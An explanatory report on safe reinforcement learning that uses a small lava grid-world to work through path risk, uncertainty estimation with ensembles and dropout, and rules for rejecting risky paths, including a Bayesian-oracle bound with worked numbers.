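# Safe reinforcement learning under uncertainty: when an agent should reject a path through a hazardous grid-world

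## What is the task, and what makes a path unsafe?

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how agents can learn by trial and error while keeping the chance of serious harm low. Researchers often develop its ideas on grid-worlds, maps of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Suppose the agent can see the whole map, including a hazard such as lava, and has to pick a route to a goal. It may still misjudge where a move will take it or which cells will hurt it, so it needs a way to decide, before it sets out, whether a route is too dangerous.

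### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and lands in a new state. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, or path. Many tasks break naturally into separate attempts called episodes, such as trips through a maze. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the possible random outcomes.

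An action's outcome can be random, so the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on what the state includes. For example, if a floor grows more slippery with every step the agent takes, the state has to include the step count.

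A robot's motors and wheels are also part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. The agent therefore has to learn whether a wheel slips, just as it has to learn where the walls are. An agent that estimates the transition probabilities, and perhaps also which states are harmful, has a model of its environment. Most of the problems discussed below come from errors in such models.

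### The running grid

One small grid, which this report calls the running grid, is enough to show nearly all of the difficulties. S marks the start, G the goal, L lava, and each dot ordinary floor.

```
top row       .   .   .   .   .
middle row    .   .   .   .   .
bottom row    S   L   L   L   G
```

The agent moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal adds 50 to its reward and ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1. Entering lava subtracts 50 and also ends the episode. Moves go where the agent intends, except that each time it tries to leave a cell directly above lava, in any direction, it slips into the lava with probability q, which it does not know.

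Two routes matter, a short path and a detour. The short path goes up once, right four times along the middle row and down onto the goal. It takes 6 moves and exposes the agent to a slip 3 times, once for each cell above the lava. The detour climbs to the top row and takes 8 moves, with no exposure. If nothing goes wrong, the short path returns 50 − 6 = 44, two points more than the detour's 42.

Caution can reduce the return by much more than that. In the walled variant of the grid, a wall closes off the top row and blocks the detour, so the only alternative to the short path is to stop. An agent that stops at the start receives no penalty or reward, for a return of 0.

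*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) calls tasks like this "reach-avoid" tasks. The agent must reach a goal state without ever entering an unsafe state, and entering one ends the attempt. The paper covers only deterministic MDPs, where every action has exactly one outcome. On the running grid, this would restrict q to 0 or 1 and exclude the hard cases, where q is between those values.

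### What the agent can see and still not know

An environment is fully observable when the agent sees its true current state. On the running grid, the agent sees its own position and the contents of all fifteen cells, but it needs more than this to plan.

For a start, q is nowhere in the picture. A grid with q = 0.02 and a grid with q = 0.10 look identical. Only attempts to leave the cells above the lava, by this agent or by another whose records it can use, will tell them apart. (The slip itself is chance, while not knowing q is ignorance that more data could cure.)

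A full view of the grid also doesn't determine how the agent will behave on a new layout, because training fitted its policy to particular maps. If somebody moves the lava, the agent observes the change accurately, but training never determined how the policy should respond to it. The policy may choose a sensible action, or it may send the agent straight ahead.

An agent also needs to know which terrain is harmful. It usually receives the map as an array of numbers, and it can't tell which numbers mark hazards until it learns their consequences from experience or a designer specifies them. In the code of DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, a suite of test environments, the lava map uses 3 for the goal and 4 for lava. The island map uses 3 for water, which the agent must avoid, and 4 for the goal. DeepMind trained agents on each map separately, so this conflict didn't matter, but an agent that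 applied what it had learned on the lava map to the island map would probably head for the water.

### Path risk

Path risk is the probability that following a given path leads into the hazard. On the short path the agent has to get away from three cells, and it gets away from each with probability 1 − q. The slips are independent, so it survives all three with probability (1 − q)³, and

path risk = 1 − (1 − q)³.

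The detour has a path risk of 0 for every value of q. The table also lists the expected returns, which include the per-move penalty for the move on which the agent slips.

| q | Path risk, short path | Expected return, short path | Expected return, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44 | 42 |
| 0.02 | 0.059 | 38.2 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 0.271 | 17.5 | 42 |

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined the risk of a policy from a given state as the probability that the agent ends up in an "error state". They also showed that an agent can learn this risk with the same methods it uses to learn returns. If the agent receives a signal of 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected total signal is the risk. Recent papers still use variants of this definition. *RECREG* (2026) uses the complement, the probability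 of never violating a safety property, and requires it to stay above a threshold although the transition probabilities are generally unknown. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the probability that an entire trajectory of fixed length is safe, again with unknown dynamics and a stated tolerance.

It matters that the number applies to the whole path, because moves that are each within a limit can together exceed it. Suppose q = 0.05 and a rule forbids any single move with more than a 10 percent chance of lava. All three exposed moves pass, but the path has a 14 percent risk. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives a different reason for labeling trajectories, rather than single states, as safe or unsafe. Some violations, such as a vehicle's average speed exceeding a limit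 over a stretch of road, do not show up in any one state.

Tracking risk is useful even though lava already carries a penalty of 50, because the penalty alone does not determine how much risk the agent will accept. Geibel and Wysotzki objected that a penalty leaves the probability of disaster unknown, and that it seems wrong to fold, say, the explosion of a chemical plant into the plant's yield when lives are at stake. The running grid example supports the first objection. On the open grid, an agent that knows q and maximizes expected return switches to the detour once the path risk passes about 2 percent. If the top row is walled off, the same agent with the same penalty keeps choosing the short path over stopping until q reaches about 0.18, where the path risk is 45 percent. Both thresholds result from the payoffs and the layout, not from anyone's decision about acceptable risk. Raising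 the lava penalty to about 390 would lower the threshold on the walled grid to 10 percent, but it would also make the agent on the open grid refuse any path riskier than half a percent.

Geibel and Wysotzki instead maximized return while keeping risk below a limit ω that the user sets. They tested this on a 6×6 grid with error states along two edges, one goal next to those edges and another in a safer corner. Each move had a 0.21 chance of going in one of the other three directions, and ω was 0.13. The lowest-risk policy kept every cell outside the error states under the limit, with an average discounted return of 0.442. The highest-return policy averaged 0.46 but put two of those cells over the limit. Their algorithm started with the lowest-risk policy and gradually gave return more weight until some cell's risk exceeded ω, which produced a policy between the two.

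They also pointed out that looking only at worst outcomes would not help on such a grid, since every policy there has the same worst case. Similarly, the worst outcome on the short path is lava whether q is 0.02 or 0.10, so a worst-case rule gives the same result for a 6 percent risk as for a 27 percent one.

### Unsafe, unlucky and already lost

A path is unsafe when its risk exceeds a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the short path is safe at q = 0.02 and unsafe at q = 0.10, with the threshold at q ≈ 0.035. People choose the tolerance, and data about slips cannot determine it.

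A path is unlucky, rather than unsafe, if its risk is within the tolerance but the trip happens to end in lava. At q = 0.02, about one trip in 17 along the short path ends that way, and an agent that accepted the path made no mistake by the standard it was given. Luck can also make an unsafe path look safe. At q = 0.10, the agent reaches the goal on 73 percent of its trips, and three trips in a row all succeed 39 percent of the time. One failure or a few successes are therefore poor evidence of whether a path is safe. In small grids, researchers can instead compute or estimate the probabilities. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), for example, evaluates policies on a grid with random deviations by their probability of reaching the goal and their probability of entering an unsafe state.

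Lava is a hazard that the agent enters in a single move, but sometimes entering a hazard becomes unavoidable before the agent reaches it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) illustrates the idea with a car and a curb. A car one kilometer from the curb has many ways to avoid it, but once the car can no longer brake or turn in time, it is certain to hit the curb even though it hasn't reached it yet.

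The running grid has no irrecoverable cells unless q = 1. In that case all three cells above the lava are irrecoverable, and the fatal move is the step onto the first of them, even though the agent reaches the lava one move later. If q is between 0 and 1, an agent that steps above the lava can still climb to the top row, but leaving the cell exposes it to the lava once, so its risk is already at least q. To avoid this risk, the agent must reject the short path before it enters the first of these cells.

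A rule that looks only one move ahead misses the move that leaves the agent with no safe action. *SafeAdapt* (2026) counts an action as unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is unsafe, and calls a state safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. In the running grid, the start is safety-critical because moving right leads directly into lava, but the agent can go up instead. The three cells above the lava are also safety-critical, and for any q above 0 every action in them is unsafe. The move that takes the agent into these cells still counts as safe, because it leads onto ordinary floor.

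The remedy is to look further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, so a perfect planner that looks that far ahead can avoid both irrecoverable states and violations. In the running example's grid, looking two moves ahead is enough. In a real environment, the number of steps needed is usually unknown, and the planner's predictions are only as accurate as its model.

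### Where the lava grid came from

The grid in the running example is based on one in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* adapts as software. The start and the goal are in the bottom corners of a 4×12 grid, with ten cliff cells between them. Each step carries a penalty of 1. A fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the player back to the start without ending the episode. An optional slippery setting sometimes moves the player at right angles to the direction it chose.

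The lava and the rewards come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind suite of environments that each isolate one safety problem on a grid no larger than 10×10. The agent receives a reward of 50 for entering a goal cell and −1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Every environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if the reward and performance functions differ, and a robustness problem if they agree but the reward is difficult to earn. They classify both environments relevant here, lava world and island navigation, as robustness problems.

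Lava world tests what happens when the map changes after training. In the published code, the start and goal are in the top corners of a floor seven cells wide and five high. Three lava cells lie between them in the top row, and three more lie in the bottom row. The quickest route during training takes 8 moves and runs alongside the upper lava. At test time the program picks one of two new maps at random. In one, the upper lava is two rows deep, which blocks the trained route, and the lower lava is gone. In the other, the lower lava is two rows deep and the upper lava is gone. The middle row is clear on all three maps, and according to a comment in the code, the agent should learn to go that way. That route takes 10 moves, so it scores two points less than the quickest one, the same difference as for the detour on the running grid.

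Leike and colleagues saw two ways for an agent to succeed. It could notice that the lava had moved and steer around it, or it could choose a route during training that kept as far from the lava as possible. They chose not to train on many versions of the map because the test maps would then no longer have been new to the agent.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested Rainbow and A2C, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time. Each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and the results exclude the worst-performing quarter of the runs. On the shifted maps, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode timed out. Running into the lava scores a little below −50 and timing out scores −100, so the averages are consistent with a mix of the two failures.

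If the experiment used the maps in the published code, an agent that simply repeated its trained route would have died on one map and reached the goal on the other, averaging about −5. Rainbow and A2C scored far lower, so failing to adapt their route doesn't fully explain their results. The new picture seems to have also disrupted behavior that would still have worked, even though these agents could see every cell.

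Island navigation concerns harm done while learning. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to a goal, and entering the water ends the episode. At every step the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, which the designers want to stay above zero during and after training. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times during training. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance signal. In the published code, the 50-point penalty for entering water applies only to the hidden performance function, and the agent's own reward has no penalty beyond the lost chance to reach the goal.

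These results didn't surprise the people who ran the tests, since neither agent had been designed to solve these problems, as Leike, Krakovna and Orseau wrote in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (2017). The scores are a baseline from 2017 and are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave. Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* still offers a version of lava world, with one layout for training and a slightly different one for testing.

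## How can an agent tell that its predictions are unreliable?

An agent that plans with a model needs to estimate how wrong the model's predictions might be. In the running example's grid, nearly everything depends on q, the chance of a slip, so in the simplest case the agent only has to work out how well it knows q.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose somebody has tested the floor thoroughly and tells the agent that q is 0.05. The short path then has a 14 percent risk. The agent still can't tell whether its next trip will end in lava, and a thousand more trips wouldn't change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

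Now suppose nobody has measured q. The short path could be harmless or almost certainly fatal, and observing a few dozen exits from the cells above the lava would largely settle which. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, gives a test for distinguishing it from inherent randomness: someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several outcomes were still possible.

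An agent that confuses the two wastes effort. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe how methods that focus training on whatever the agent predicts badly can get stuck on noise, which stays unpredictable however much the agent trains on it. On the running grid, such an agent would keep going back to the cells above the lava long after it had learned q.

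The boundary between chance and what the agent can learn depends on what its model includes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the result of a toss better than chance. Similarly, if the agent slips only on wet tiles, a moisture sensor would let it learn to predict some of the slips it had counted as chance.

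Which data the agent can collect also matters. If the floor above the lava either grips perfectly or not at all (q is 0 or 1), an agent that always takes the detour could make a million trips without learning which, while a single exit from a cell above the lava would settle it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty cannot be reduced by any amount of the usual data but can be removed by one observation of a different kind.

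### Counting slips

When only one probability is unknown, the agent can judge how reliable its estimate is by counting the observations behind it. Suppose it has left cells above the lava 20 times and has never slipped. The observed slip rate is 0, so an agent that relied on this estimate alone would assign the short path no risk on the basis of only 20 moves.

A confidence bound takes the number of trials into account. If the slip rate is q, the chance of 20 clean exits in a row is (1 − q)^20. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

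(1 − q)^20 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If the slip rate q were above 0.139, a clean record this long would have been less than 5 percent likely. At that upper bound, the short path has a 36 percent risk. After 200 clean exits, the bound would fall to 0.015, and the path's risk at the bound would fall to about 4 percent.

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of q is before any data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior mean after 20 clean exits is 1/22, or about 0.045. Averaging the path risk over the posterior gives 12.5 percent.

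The same 20 exits can support path risk estimates of 0, 12.5 or 36 percent, and the agent needs a rule for choosing which estimate to compare with its risk tolerance.

All three figures assume that the cells above the lava share one slip rate. If each cell had its own rate and the agent had left each about seven times, the upper bound on any one cell's rate would be about 0.35. In a large environment, the agent will never have visited most states, so it has no counts for them and must generalize from the states it has visited.

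### Posteriors and their priors

A posterior weights each candidate value of q by its prior plausibility and by how well it predicts the data. The agent can use this distribution to compute the risk of a whole path, but it has to account for all three exposures sharing the same unknown q. The safe way to simulate this is to draw one value of q and keep it for the entire trip. With no data and a uniform prior, that gives the short path a risk of 75 percent. Drawing a new value at each exposed cell gives 87.5 percent, because it treats q as if it changed between steps. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction for learned models, noting that keeping one model for a whole episode preserves the dependence between steps, which redrawing at each step generally loses.

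A wrong prior can make an agent underestimate a danger. Suppose the designers carry over a prior from a drier floor, equivalent to a record of one slip in 100 exits. The true q is 0.10, and the agent slips twice in its first 20 exits. (Assume it can try again after each slip.) Its posterior mean is 0.025, and it estimates the path risk at 7 percent when the true figure is 27 percent. With a tolerance of 10 percent, it would take the path. With a uniform prior, it would estimate the risk at 34 percent from the same 20 exits. More data eventually corrects the estimate, but slowly. After 200 exits with 20 slips, the posterior mean under the drier-floor prior is still only 0.07.

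A neural network has thousands or millions of unknown weights, and computing their exact posterior is impractical. Ensembles and dropout are substitutes that require less computation.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights and often on different random samples of the data. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues explain that picking a member at random works roughly like drawing from a posterior. In the usual formulas, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ensemble's prediction is the mean of its members' predictions, and the disagreement is the mean squared distance of those predictions from that mean.

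When the networks in an ensemble disagree, their predictions may be unreliable, because training draws them toward the same answer where data is plentiful, but they can differ where it is sparse. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) treats this disagreement as a good indicator of error in a learned model, assuming the networks are flexible enough to represent the environment.

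Suppose five models estimate the risk of one path at 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The mean is 0.12, and the standard deviation is larger, at about 0.14. Four of the estimates are 0.10 or lower, so the mean depends heavily on the fifth. The model that produced it may be the only one that learned something about this path, or it may just be badly trained.

The disagreement can be separated from the chance that each model predicts. Score a trip as 1 if it ends in lava and 0 if not. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which for the mean estimate of 0.12 is 0.106. This equals the average variance within the models plus the variance between them:

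0.12 × 0.88 = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − 0.12)²

0.106 ≈ 0.085 + 0.020 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

The 0.085 is the aleatoric part and the 0.020 is the epistemic part. If all five models had predicted 0.12, the mean and the total would have been the same, but the epistemic part would have been 0. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), the epistemic part for an exact Bayesian predictor is the extra squared error to expect because the true probability is unknown.

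The same calculation works for the other cases on the short path:

| What the agent knows | Mean path risk | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q is exactly 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0 |
| Nothing about q (uniform prior) | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.107 | 0.080 |
| 20 clean exits (uniform prior) | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| Five models' estimates | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.085 | 0.020 |

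The agent with 20 clean exits and the agent with a known q have similar total variances, although the first could still learn a lot. The aleatoric part is also an estimate. If the model that predicted a probability of 0.40 is right, the outcome's true variance is 0.24, not the estimated 0.085.

Dropout provides a kind of ensemble that requires training only one network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units, normally only during training. If it stays on during prediction, repeated passes on the same input give different answers. *When to ASK* (2026) uses the variance between these answers to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

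The variance between dropout passes depends on how many units the designers switch off. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses ten dropout passes through a model of a four-legged robot and stops a simulated trajectory when the variance reaches a threshold. The threshold was 0.083 at a dropout rate of 10 percent and 0.385 at 80 percent. An agent therefore must check this variance against real prediction errors before using it to measure how much it doesn't know.

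### When the members are wrong together

Disagreement among the models can only reveal errors they don't share. If all five learn from records made before somebody polished the floor, they will agree on a slip rate that is too low. If none of them can represent the difference between wet and dry tiles, that difference will appear as randomness in their predictions. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues more generally that when a method doesn't account for bias, it overstates aleatoric uncertainty and understates epistemic uncertainty.

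*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests a published five-member ensemble that predicts a walking robot's movements. The test uses ten 20-second recordings, cut into 20 separate trajectories, and compares the members' disagreement with the actual prediction error in two ways.

Larger disagreement went with larger error. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means that disagreement and error put the predictions in exactly the same order and 0 means no relation. Disagreement was a better guide to error than assuming that later predictions are worse.

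The second question was whether the disagreement matched the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent should fall within one standard deviation, but only 4.6 percent did. Even for predictions one step ahead, where no earlier error could have built up, only 16 percent did.

Part of the explanation is that the five models share 89 percent of their parameters, so they share most of their mistakes. The published program also feeds the models' average prediction back to all of them at every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. He also trained his own ensembles. With the models predicting separately, coverage was 60 percent for fully independent networks and 46 percent for networks with shared parts, but this comparison used only four trajectories,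 too few to establish the difference.

These results come from one robot walking with one gait. The published model may also have trained on the test recordings, in which case the long-range results probably overstate its accuracy. Still, the difference between ranking and size matters for path planning. Such an ensemble could help an agent notice that it knows less about one path than another, but the agent couldn't treat "0.12 plus or minus 0.14" as a range that probably contains the true risk.

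Rescaling the predicted uncertainty helps somewhat. Singh fitted a separate correction for each prediction length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth, a procedure closely related to conformal calibration. After correction, close to 68 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, however, only 84 percent fell within two standard deviations instead of 95, so large errors were still more common than the corrected range implied. A single correction for all lengths would not have worked, because the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps.

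### Unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement among models can stop indicating error when an agent leaves familiar situations, which is when it most needs a warning. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied five separately trained models that predict image features of what a simulated running robot's camera will show next. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations produced by a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 in those produced by random behavior, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relation. A follow-up that tested the two factors separately found that unfamiliar starting situations and unfamiliar actions each weakened the relation.

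An agent can use a novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, to score how far an input lies from the training data. On the running grid, the detector could flag a map on which the lava has moved, but it would miss a change in q, which is invisible. It might also flag a harmless new floor color.

Vakalis also found that disagreement predicted error better than distance from the training data did. Its rank correlation with error was 0.776 in one family of models and 0.417 in another, compared with 0.521 and 0.140 for distance. An equal-weight combination of the two had worked slightly better than disagreement alone in the family where she developed it, but it did slightly worse in both new families. She tested only one formula on one simulated task, so other combinations may do better.

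A wider comparison of methods also suggests that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting a model's own errors are separate abilities. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods, including dropout and ensembles, on image classification. One set of 10,000 photographs had about fifty human labels per image, which they used to estimate the true probability of each label and how much of each model's error was avoidable. They ranked the methods by how well they detected avoidable error, and again by how well they detected images from outside the training set.

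The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the outside images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they didn't. The correlations were higher, 0.64 and 0.47, on a task of estimating people's ages from photographs. A good score on a novelty benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find the paths whose risk an agent has misjudged, although the comparison did not include path planning.

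### Long chains of predictions

Small errors grow over a path. If the agent estimates q as 0.04 when it is really 0.05, it underestimates the risk of the short path by about 3 percentage points. On a similar path past 20 lava cells, it would be off by about 8 points. When a model simulates a trajectory step by step, each predicted state also becomes the input for the next prediction, so one mistake can make all the later predictions wrong.

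Disagreement doesn't always rise as the errors build up. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the type of model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns from camera images by simulating the future in a compressed internal form. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated robot tasks and added a five-member ensemble to measure disagreement. They then compared the model's 50-step simulations with what the same actions did in the physics simulator that served as the real environment.

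From familiar starting points, the error grew steadily while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions drift back toward situations well covered by its training data, whether or not the robot would really end up there. On the running grid, the equivalent would be a model that is uncertain about what happens after a slip, predicts that the agent is back on the middle row, and confidently predicts the rest of the trip from there. The predicted rewards were also too high, so the errors made plans look better than they were. By contrast, when a model predicted the robot's physical state directly, its predictions became unstable far from the training data, and disagreement was high.

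Frauenknecht and colleagues decide when to stop a simulation by adding up the uncertainty along the whole simulated path. This accounts for small errors that accumulate, but only if the uncertainty measure reflects them at each step.

### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect measure of prediction error would not measure risk. In the running example's grid, every member of a well-trained ensemble would predict that moving right from the start leads into lava, so their disagreement would be 0 while the risk was 100 percent. The five-model example avoids this problem because its members predict the path's risk, so their mean estimates the danger, but many ensembles predict only the next state.

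*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested a planner that treats disagreement between predictions of the next state as a sign of danger. A simulated robot used distance sensors to cross a 10-meter-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Disagreement correlated only weakly with collisions (0.108). The robot collided in 26 percent of 200 episodes when the planner ignored disagreement, and in 34 percent when it heavily penalized disagreement. Wang attributes the increase to the penalty pushing the robot toward predictable areas, which in narrow passages were often close to obstacles. With the same planner and movement model, a small network trained on past collisions reduced the rate to 14 percent.

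Wang limits his conclusion to settings like this test, where the robot couldn't observe everything that mattered. He writes that penalties on disagreement give more sensible results when the agent can observe the full state and the environment changes smoothly. The grid in the running example meets the first condition but not the second, because one slip can take the agent from ordinary floor into lava. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confusion by using a safety filter that keeps the agent away from both predicted failures and uncertain regions.

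Planning makes overconfidence worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy that searches for the highest predicted return will also find the places where the model overestimates that return. Suppose ten paths each have a true risk of 10 percent, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 5 or 15 percent, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, so tests on randomly chosen paths would not reveal overconfidence. But an agent that picks the path with the lowest estimate will almost always choose one it estimates at 5 percent and face a risk of 10 percent.

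## How does an uncertain prediction become a decision to reject a path?

After 20 exits without a slip, the agent on the running grid could reasonably estimate the short path's risk at 0, 12.5 or 36 percent. A rejection rule determines which estimate to use by reducing what the agent knows to a single number, and it forbids the path if that number exceeds the tolerance. This section uses an illustrative tolerance of 0.2 unless stated otherwise.

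### Four rules, one record

Write R(q) = 1 − (1 − q)³ for the risk of the short path when the slip rate is q. Most rejection rules are versions of these four:

- **Point estimate.** Reject if R(q̂) > 0.2, where q̂ is the agent's single best guess, here the observed slip rate.
- **Average.** Reject if the mean of R(q) over all plausible models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is above 0.2.
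- **Mean plus margin.** Reject if mean + k × SD > 0.2, where SD is the standard deviation of R(q) across the models and the designer picks k.
- **Worst plausible model.** Reject if any slip rate that the data have not ruled out gives R(q) > 0.2.

| Rule | Risk after 20 clean exits | Decision | Clean exits needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0 | accept | 1 |
| Average (uniform prior) | 0.125 | accept | 11 |
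| Mean plus one SD (uniform prior) | 0.235 | reject | 25 |
| Worst model within the 95% bound | 0.362 | reject | 41 |

Relying on the point estimate clearly makes the agent accept the short path too easily. If q were really 0.20, the path would have a 49 percent risk, yet the agent would accept it after a single clean exit, which happens 80 percent of the time on such a floor.

Averaging is easier to defend. If the prior is right, the agent has a 12.5 percent chance of ending up in lava on its next trip. But the averaging rule accepts the path even though the same posterior gives a 21 percent chance that the path risk on this particular floor exceeds 0.2, which this report defines as unsafe. That may be acceptable to someone who counts accidents across many different floors, but it is less acceptable to someone who has to send the agent down the same path every day.

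The margin should include only the standard deviation that measures disagreement between models. Suppose an agent knows that q is exactly 0.05, which gives a path risk of 0.143, within the tolerance. The outcome of the trip is still random, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and adding that would raise the total to 0.49 and make the agent reject a path it knows to be acceptable. An ensemble whose models share mistakes will still produce a margin that is too small. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) instead bases the margin on N, the number of visits to a state. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many visits halve it. It also depends on a constant for the initial model error, which someone has to estimate from past data or knowledge of the task.

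"Worst" can refer to the worst model or the worst outcome, and the two give very different rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* uses outcomes. Its model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over s′ in the set of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward (with a large penalty for unsafe states), and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the set always contains the true next state and the penalty is large enough, the action with the highest value is safe whenever that value is at least what the agent could earn by staying safe forever at the lowest possible reward. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where the set reflects only what the agent doesn't know. On the running grid, the rule would ignore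 how likely a slip is, a weakness of worst-outcome rules that Geibel and Wysotzki pointed out. The agent should therefore look for the worst value of q instead of the worst outcome.

For training agents, the same paper replaced the minimum with an average. The average worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and harmed exploration.

### Which theories count as plausible?

A worst-case rule works well only if its list of plausible models is long enough to include the true one. But the list can't include every model that remains possible, because almost any path is unsafe under at least one of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for choosing the list, with a guarantee. The paper calls each candidate model a theory, meaning a full account of how the environment generates data. In the running grid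 example, a theory is a value of q.

The agent sorts the theories from most to least probable, given the data. It then admits the n-th theory if

P(theory n | data) ≥ α × [P(theory 1 | data) + … + P(theory n | data)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. A smaller α admits more theories. The agent rejects an action if any admitted theory puts the probability of harm above the tolerance.

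Take three slip rates, equally likely at the start, and the usual 20 clean exits:

| Slip rate | Prior | Chance of 20 clean exits | Posterior | Path risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.818 | 0.689 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 1/3 | 0.358 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.488 |

The average path risk is 0.068, so an agent that uses the average accepts the path by a comfortable margin. Under the new rule, the decision depends on whether the list includes the slip rate of 0.20, which has a posterior probability of just under 1 percent.

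| α | Slip rates admitted | Highest path risk | Decision | Probability that the bound always holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.030 | accept | no guarantee |
| 0.05 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.143 | accept | at least 85% |
| 0.005 | all three | 0.488 | reject | at least 98.5% |

The last column comes from the paper's main theorem. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the list at every time step. The highest risk on the list is then at least as high as the true risk. With a prior of 1/3, the guaranteed probability is 1 − 3α.

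The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. New data can raise or lower this number, but they don't raise it on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a one-in-ten chance of rising tenfold, buying the stock and waiting for that rise would be profitable on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Any theory with a posterior of at least α gets onto the list.

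Suppose q is 0.20. With α = 0.05, the agent fails by dropping the true theory after 12 clean exits in a row, which happens 7 percent of the time on this floor. With α = 0.005, it does so after 24, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. Even at this stricter setting, an agent that has seen 20 clean exits in a row would accept the short path after four more.

The guarantee covers all time steps at once, so the agent may check again after every exit and set off as soon as the rule allows. The 95 percent confidence bound is valid only for a number of exits fixed in advance. If the agent keeps recalculating the bound until the result allows it to set off, it will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

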